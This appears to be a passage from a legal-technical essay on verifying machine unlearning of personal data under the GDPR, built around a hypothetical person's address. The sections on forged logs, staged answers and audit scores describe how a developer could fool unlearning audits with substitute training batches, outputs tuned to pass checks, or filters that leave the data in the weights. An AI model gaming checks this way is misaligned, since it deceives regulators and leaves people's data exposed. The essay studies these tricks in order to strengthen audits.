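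"Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten" proposes a definition called deletion-as-control, which lets a company use a person's data freely until she asks for deletion. After that, there must be a plausible explanation for the company's stored data that does not involve her, given what everyone else sent. Suppose a program starts with a secret random digit, adds each number it receives and keeps only the last digit of the total. It starts with 4, Anna Berger sends 5 and Bob sends 3, so it stores 2. A starting digit of 9 and Bob's 3 would also give 2, and 9 was as likely as 4. Under this definition, the program can therefore honour Berger's request without changing what it stores.

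For much the same reason, a model trained with strong differential privacy needs no change after a request. This departs from the retraining standard, under which a model would have to become about as useless as one trained on nothing if everyone in the training data asked for deletion. The differentially private model could stay as accurate as before. Cohen and colleagues disagree with critics who say that a definition can't be sound if it lets a company do nothing and claim success. The GDPR supports them to the extent that the model never held identifiable information. But a privacy guarantee for one page is much weaker for an address repeated across 40 pages.

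Both definitions also give the right to delete data to the person who supplied it. Garg and colleagues give guarantees only to people who ask to delete what they submitted themselves. Cohen and colleagues allow Bob's copy of Alice's post to survive when she deletes the original. Anna Berger could therefore have her own flute-lesson page deleted, but the 39 copies could stay in the model. Article 17 covers all 40 because it depends on whom the data is about. California's right to delete information collected "from the consumer" is closer to the two definitions.

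Cohen and colleagues admit that their definition cannot measure effort. It cannot describe protection that stops a casual searcher but not a determined one, as Google's delisting does. European law relies heavily on that distinction in its test of what means someone is reasonably likely to use. Meeting either definition is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for satisfying Article 17.

### How the ground for erasure changes the answer

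So far we have assumed only that Anna Berger has a valid ground for erasure. Which ground she has affects how much the developer must remove and whether it can cite cost as a reason to remove less.

Developers rarely have consent for scraped pages, so suppose she also typed her address into the chatbot and allowed the developer to train on her chats. If she withdraws consent, the earlier training remains lawful under Article 7. But the developer needs another legal basis to keep storing the address in the weights, and a filter doesn't provide one. Bogen and colleagues similarly suggest that suppressing outputs may be irrelevant if the complaint is about lack of consent. Approximate unlearning would be enough if it left nothing identifiable from the chat in the weights.

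The developer might reply that the model also learned the address from 40 public pages, which the developer uses on the basis of legitimate interest rather than her consent. She should therefore object to that use too, because withdrawing consent alone may change very little in either model.

Approximate unlearning is most likely to be enough when she objects under Article 21, because the developer can continue if it has compelling grounds that override her interests. If it has made the address very hard to extract from the hosted model and a filter blocks any answers that still reveal it, the developer can argue that little risk remains to weigh against the cost of retraining. The same trace of the address in the open-weight model weighs more heavily in her favour, since the developer can't filter the answers or limit the number of attempts to extract it. If she objects only to the chatbot's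 answers, blocking them may be enough.

If the developer trained on her pages unlawfully, no balancing test weighs the model's usefulness against her claim. Approximate unlearning could still end her own claim if nothing identifiable about her remains, but an authority might also want to order the developer to give up what it gained. Cohen and colleagues argue that differential privacy should not protect a company from such an order if it collected the data without proper consent. They note that other researchers seem to disagree and have called differential privacy the "gold standard" for making a company give up what it gained from data. Cohen and colleagues have the better argument, because a privacy guarantee limits what a model reveals about each person but lets the company keep the benefit of everyone's data combined. The authority could order the developer to withdraw both models even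 if neither still contained her address.

An inaccurate statement needs different treatment. If she moved away two years ago, all 40 pages are out of date and the chatbot sends people to the new tenants' door. Article 16 gives her a right to correction, and Article 5 requires controllers to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data. Here the argument from reasonable effort does have a basis in the text, even for the developer's own copy. Grasshoff and colleagues point out that a developer can correct a model by unlearning the old fact and training it on the new one. But she may not want a chatbot to know her new address, in which case removing the old one would suit her better.

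If the model generated a false address that appears on no training page, there is no forget set, and retraining may not help. The developer can block the false answer in the hosted model. For the open-weight model, the developer would have to edit the weights and publish them again, and anyone using the old copy could still get the wrong address.

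## What proof a regulator could demand

Suppose the developer applies an unlearning method to the hosted model and tells Anna Berger that it has erased her address. She doubts it and complains to the data protection authority. Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires the developer to be able to demonstrate that it complies with the law, so she does not have to prove that the address is still in the weights. Article 58 also lets the authority audit the developer, order it to provide information, and obtain access to the data, premises and equipment the authority needs to see.

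The GDPR does not specify what a convincing demonstration would contain. The closest thing to a list is in paragraphs 44 to 58 of Opinion 28/2024.

### The evidence in Opinion 28/2024

The EDPB wrote its list for developers that claim their whole model is anonymous. If anonymising data counts as erasing it, a developer answering one person's request has to show much the same thing about that person. An authority may consider four kinds of evidence:

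- **Design:** how the developer chose its sources, what personal data it filtered out, whether its training method limited memorisation (for example through differential privacy), and what it did to make outputs safer
- **Audits:** internal or external reviews, including code reviews, which check that the developer built the model as planned
- **Attack tests:** the scope, frequency, quantity and quality of tests against known attacks, such as membership inference and the reproduction of training text
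- **Documentation:** the risk assessments, the data protection officer's advice, the amount of training data relative to the number of parameters, and a record of who ran which tests, when, how and with what results

Paragraph 44 adds that the assessment should consider direct access to the model, so testing the finished chatbot is not enough.

No item on the list is decisive, and a developer may use other methods that protect people equally well.

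Under paragraph 55, a developer's successful test against well-known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". Hu and colleagues found that a model that seems to have forgotten everything when questioned may still fail an audit of its probabilities.

Most of this evidence concerns the model as a whole, so the authority would also need tests that use Anna Berger's name. In its 2026 draft on anonymisation, the EDPB wants developers to keep the records after such tests finish and recommends repeating the assessment from time to time.

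### How much a query test can prove

The simplest test is to ask the chatbot for her address many times. Suppose the tester sends 10,000 independent queries and the address never appears. If p is the chance that one query reveals it, the chance of seeing no disclosure at all is (1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰. The upper limit on p at 95 percent confidence is the value that would produce such a clean result only 5 percent of the time:

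(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0003

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 0.03 percent, or 30 disclosures in 100,000 similar queries. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of queries in the test.

In the earlier example, unlearning reduced the chance that the model would output her full address to 1 in 100,000, while the chance for a comparable address in Graz was 1 in 10 million. A test with 10,000 queries would miss her address about 90 percent of the time. The tester would need 300,000 queries that never produced the address to lower the upper limit on that chance to 1 in 100,000, and 30 million to lower it to the level of the comparable address.

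Someone with access to the model's probabilities can skip all this and directly compare the probability of her address with those of other addresses. This test takes less work and is more sensitive, so a developer that offers an authority only chatbot queries is offering the weaker test.

The calculation also assumes that the queries are independent and resemble the ones people will send. If the chatbot always chooses the most likely token, repeating a prompt 10,000 times amounts to one test. If the tester tries 100 wordings 100 times each, the result doesn't cover the 101st wording, which may be the one that reveals the data. If the filter is on, the test may measure only the filter, so the tester should run it with the filter on and again with it off.

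A regulator should not always demand zero disclosures, because a model can guess a fact it was never trained on. A model retrained without any page about Anna Berger would still name Graz as her home town about 300 times in 10,000 attempts. If a model altered to forget her never named Graz in as many attempts, the developer had probably trained it to avoid the word.

### Why weights cannot prove their own history

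Even full access to a model's weights does not show a regulator how the developer arrived at them. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that training with a record and training without it can lead to the same weights.

Each training step uses the average slope over a batch of records. Suppose that, for one weight, Anna Berger's page has a slope of −8 and the other page in its batch has a slope of 2, so the average is −3. Two unrelated pages with slopes of −4 and −2 have the same average, so they would move the weight by the same amount. Matching billions of weights at once is much harder, but Thudi and colleagues found closely matching substitute batches when using standard models and datasets.

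A dishonest developer could use this to "unlearn" her page without touching the model. It would edit its training log, replacing every batch that contained her page, and present the edited log as proof that it had never used the page. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can't prove unlearning by pointing to its final weights. It can only prove that it ran a particular procedure, and only if outsiders can check that procedure.

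They are right about the history of a model, but Article 17 mainly concerns what the developer still holds. If the weights make Lindengasse 14 far more likely than other addresses after her name, the model contains her address. An accurate log doesn't rule this out, because the model may have learned the address from the nine pages that the developer missed. An authority therefore has good reason to ask for both evidence about the procedure and tests of the resulting model.

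### Forged logs

To check a training log, an auditor repeats some of the recorded steps and compares the results with the recorded weights. The two seldom match exactly, because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. A forger can therefore list substitute batches in the log without being detected, if the substitutes change the results by no more than these ordinary differences.

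So far, forgeries don't seem accurate enough to fool a strict auditor. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the ordinary noise in several kinds of network, including transformers. The errors left by existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor who tolerates only ordinary noise would catch them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) gives a mathematical limit on how common suitable substitute data can be, and this limit falls steeply as the auditor tightens the tolerance. That is reassuring, but a forger searches for substitutes deliberately and needs to find only a few.

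*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a second trick, which involves no forgery. The developer actually retrains from scratch without the deleted records, so every step in the log checks out exactly. But the developer also picks the batches, and wherever the original training used a deleted record, it substitutes the most similar remaining one. The new model therefore learns much of what the old one had learned.

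This trick is more worrying for photographs than for addresses. Another photograph of a tabby cat can stand in for a deleted one, but no page about somebody else would teach the model where Anna Berger lives. A page about her that the developer failed to find, however, would be an ideal substitute. An auditor could make the trick harder by choosing the random order of the batches. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes defences against both the random search for substitutes and the use of similar records.

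*zkUnlearner* is one of several systems that replace the log with a cryptographic proof. The developer commits to its data, then proves, without revealing the data or the weights, that it carried out the agreed steps. Zhang and colleagues also describe a version that runs the procedure inside a protected area of a processor. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) proposes that developers submit such proofs together with logs and test results. But generating the proofs takes time, and the GDPR normally allows only a month to respond to an erasure request.

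A cryptographic proof that a developer ran an unlearning procedure is only as useful as the procedure is effective. A developer could prove that it ran gradient ascent on 31 pages, but this would not help Anna Berger much if her address were still in the weights afterward.

### Staged answers

A developer facing a simple test can cheat more easily by changing the model's answers than by forging a log. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, assumes that a dishonest provider may adjust its final model specifically to pass the checks. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) tested attacks on image classifiers. One attack works without adjusting the model. It recognises the images that someone has asked to have removed and returns scores copied from images the model never trained on. Another retrains only the final layer.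 On average, the attacks fooled tests that relied on outputs about 97 percent of the time.

An output filter on a chatbot has much the same effect, even when the developer has no wish to deceive anyone.

Zhou and colleagues propose comparing the model's internal representations before and after unlearning. Their test checks whether these changed more for the removed images than for similar images that stayed, and it rejected over 99 percent of the staged answers. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) also argues for examining a language model's internals instead of relying on its behaviour.

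A model's representations can change without a person's address being removed. An honest developer could also fail a test that looks for such a change, because if the model had memorised nothing about the person, successful erasure would leave its representations almost as they were.

Any score can mislead if developers optimise for it. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) want developers to give people evidence of deletion. They compare the original and unlearned models to check whether the probability of the removed text fell more than that of the remaining text. None of the eleven methods they tested provided this evidence while also forgetting well, preserving the model's abilities and hiding the deletion from outsiders.

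As a remedy, Tiwary and colleagues train the model to widen the gap that their audit measures. The finished system then drafts answers with the original model and discards any that the audit score flags. This improves the scores, but the service still depends on the weights that contain the deleted data. A regulator that looked only at the score could approve an output filter as erasure.

### Planted records

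An auditor can also prepare a test before training begins. In the usual version, people add altered records to the training data, such as pictures with deliberately wrong labels, and later ask the developer to remove them. If the model still gives the wrong labels, the developer has not removed the records.

A regulator could adapt this to chatbots by publishing pages about invented people, waiting for developers to scrape them, and then requesting their erasure. This would be a cheap way to find companies that ignore requests, without exposing anyone's real data. But the retraining trick of Zhang and colleagues also works against tests with planted records, and Grasshoff and colleagues point out that the results depend heavily on how the tester designs the markers and prompts. A successful test would be evidence that the company's procedure works on the invented people, but it would not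 establish that the company found all 40 pages about Anna Berger.

### Retrained models as a reference

A membership inference test can be run on her actual pages, but its score means little without something to compare it with. The most accurate methods train many comparison models, some with the record and some without it. Gu and colleagues estimate that a leading method takes about 4.8 hours on a graphics processor for a single small photograph, typically with 512 comparison models. Their method trains only two and takes 88 percent less time. For a large language model, even two comparison models would require two full training runs.

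Another test, which needs less computation, compares the deleted records with other records that the model never used. If the test can't tell the two groups apart, its AUC is close to 0.5, and many researchers take this as a sign of forgetting. Gulati and Wunder (2026) found in *Deletion You Can Check* that this can be badly wrong. They fine-tuned two small language models on a set of records, then repeated the fine-tuning without some of them. On a collection of book excerpts, the models that had never been fine-tuned on the deleted records scored 0.122 and 0.257, so the test would have rejected a perfect deletion.

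The comparison records seem to have been the problem, at least for one of the models. The benchmark used records that the base model had probably not seen in its original training, so they differed from the deleted records from the start. When Gulati and Wunder drew comparison records from the same source as the deleted ones, the score rose from 0.257 to 0.523.

They therefore try out a test on a retrained model before using it to judge an unlearning method. The method then has to meet all of these conditions in the same run:

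- the AUC is between 0.45 and 0.55
- the error on the deleted records moves at least half as far as it does with retraining
- the error on the remaining records moves by no more than a fifth of that distance
- perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, rises by no more than 10 percent

One experiment tested three approximate methods on the only combination of model and data for which the membership test had proved valid and results were available. No setting of any method passed. The experiment was small and covered only records added in fine-tuning, so it doesn't prove that unlearning fails in general, but it shows that a regulator should ask how a developer knows its test works.

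This approach requires fewer retrained references, because Gulati and Wunder retrain a few times to validate the test, not once for every request. That is realistic for a bank that fine-tunes a small model on its customers' letters. The developer of a large chatbot might validate its test on smaller models, or use its next scheduled model as a rough reference, although that model would differ in many other ways.

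The EDPB's draft on anonymisation suggests comparing results produced with and without a person's records, which gives authorities a reason to ask for such references.

### Testing a claimed ε

A certificate with a small ε would be better evidence than any of these tests. But ε is a property of the unlearning procedure, so it can't be read from the model's weights. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also assumes in its economic model of audits that the auditor can't observe ε directly.

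An auditor can still catch a false claim. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, divide some of the training data into batches, train a network with a random half of them, and then unlearn that half. They repeat this many times, each time guessing from the unlearned network which batches it was trained with. If they guess right more often than the claimed ε allows, the claim is false.

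For methods whose proofs applied to the network, the test could only establish that ε was above a value close to zero. For methods without a valid proof, the test often showed that ε was above 50, which is so high that there is practically no guarantee. One method, whose proof requires a bowl-shaped error curve, had an ε of at least 142.5 in a network that classified photographs.

A low result proves much less. The test also gave values near zero for a certified method when the researchers set its target ε to 100,000, which is too high to guarantee any meaningful protection. Either the method protects data far better than its proof guarantees, or the attack was too weak to find the leak. A test with too few runs can also fail to prove a leak. In a simpler test with ten runs, even perfect guessing could not establish that ε was above zero.

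### The options compared

| Evidence | What a good result supports | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries about one person | The tested prompts rarely reveal her data | The chatbot, and preferably the model's probabilities | Low |
| Planted records | The company's procedure works on those records | A way of adding records before training | Low, but needs planning |
| Membership tests against retrained models | The model predicts her pages no better than comparable pages it never used | Her pages, the model's probabilities and retrained models | Very high for a large model |
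| Certified ε | No test of the weights can do much better than the stated limit | The code, the proof and its assumptions | Lower accuracy, and no certificate yet for a large chatbot |
| Logged or cryptographically proved procedure | The developer ran the agreed steps on the agreed data | Logs and saved weights, or a proof system | Storage, computation and delay |
| Scheduled retraining | The deleted pages had no effect on the new model | Training files and the record of the new run | Low if the developer was going to retrain anyway, but the person has to wait |

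Certificates, logs and retraining all rely on the developer's list of pages being correct. Queries about Anna Berger don't depend on that list, so an authority should want them alongside every other kind of evidence, even though they are weak on their own.

### A graded standard

An authority could reasonably ask for more proof where a mistake would do more harm. Article 24 of the GDPR ties a controller's measures to the risk for the people concerned, paragraph 46 of Opinion 28/2024 allows different levels of testing for public and internal models, and CNIL already weighs the sensitivity of the data when it considers whether a developer must retrain. Together, these texts could support a scale like this:

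| Case | Evidence to demand |
|---|---|
| Any request | Records of the search and deletion, queries in many wordings with the filter on and off, a comparison of probabilities with similar people, and a date for the next model trained without her pages |
| Sensitive data, or a person in danger | All of the evidence for an ordinary request, repeated by an independent tester, with a filter in place at once and either early retraining or tests validated on retrained models |
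| Public weights | All of the evidence for an ordinary request, plus attempts to recover the data after compression and further fine-tuning, before the developer publishes the corrected version |
| Small or fine-tuned models | Retraining without the records, with a log that an auditor can check |

In an ordinary case, the tester would rely mainly on comparing probabilities. The tester could take 999 similar addresses in Graz and rank them together with Lindengasse 14 by the probability the model gives each one after Anna Berger's name. If Lindengasse 14 comes first by a wide margin, the model still holds her address. If it comes last by a wide margin, the developer has probably suppressed it too strongly, which could reveal that she asked for erasure. A model that had never used her pages would probably rank it somewhere in the middle.

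The hosted model would fail, because her address is still 100 times as likely as the others. The authority might let the service continue with a filter until the next scheduled model replaces the current one, particularly if retraining is only a few months away. The authority would have less reason to wait with the open-weight model, because a filter doesn't help there.

An authority also has to decide how much to reveal about its audits. Lin and colleagues find that it gets more compliance for the money by announcing how intensively it will inspect than by keeping this secret, because companies adjust to inspections they know about. Their model assumes certified unlearning and a simple error curve, so its exact figures won't apply to chatbots. Announcing the number of tests is also different from publishing the prompts, which a developer could add to its filter.

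In the same model, the auditor finds a breach if a company fails any one of its tests. This rule would also catch innocent companies. If a compliant company has a 1 percent chance of failing each of 20 independent tests, it has an 18 percent chance of failing at least one. A regulator should therefore investigate a single failure further before imposing a fine.

### Objections to the standard

Developers will object to the cost. The objection is reasonable for retrained reference models, so the scale reserves them for the most serious cases and allows validated tests as an alternative to early retraining. It is much weaker for the basic evidence, because computing the probability of a thousand addresses takes very little time compared with training a model, and a developer can automate the process for later requests.

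Testing also requires data that the developer is supposed to erase. The developer can't check whether the model still favours Lindengasse 14 without the address, and several of the methods compare the new model with the old one, which still contains the data. Article 17(3) lets a controller keep data needed for legal claims, but this shouldn't become an excuse to keep everything indefinitely. Anna Berger could supply the address again for each test, and the developer could delete it afterwards. The old model could stay in a locked archive until the complaint is resolved.

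A test limited to one name and a list of ordinary street addresses carries little risk of exposing other people, a concern Grasshoff and colleagues raise about testing.

They also consider it debatable how far Article 11 allows authorities to require such audits. That argument is weak once Anna Berger has identified herself. A company that only uses the model through an online service may have no access to the probabilities. It can run queries, but the developer would have to run the fuller tests.

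The hardest objection to answer is that nobody has agreed on a pass mark. The EDPB has put no number on an "insignificant" likelihood, and researchers' limits vary. Gulati and Wunder accept an AUC of up to 0.55, which they call an engineering tolerance, not proof that the models are equivalent. Gu and colleagues suggest that a membership test should flag a deleted record at most about 1 percent more often than it would if the model had never used the record.

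Technical standards could eventually settle this, but work on them is at an early stage. The EDPB refers to a 2024 taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An authority can use the taxonomy to check whether a developer has overlooked a known attack, but it doesn't specify how low an attack's success rate has to be. Grasshoff and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that no standard mechanisms existed for verifying unlearning. PANAME, a project of CNIL and its partners, may fill part of this gap.

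Until there is an agreed threshold, an authority could require the developer to choose its own threshold, comparison group and prompts before it runs the tests, and to explain those choices in writing. A developer that sets the threshold after seeing the results can always choose one that its model passes. Gulati and Wunder fixed their limits before their final experiments for this reason.
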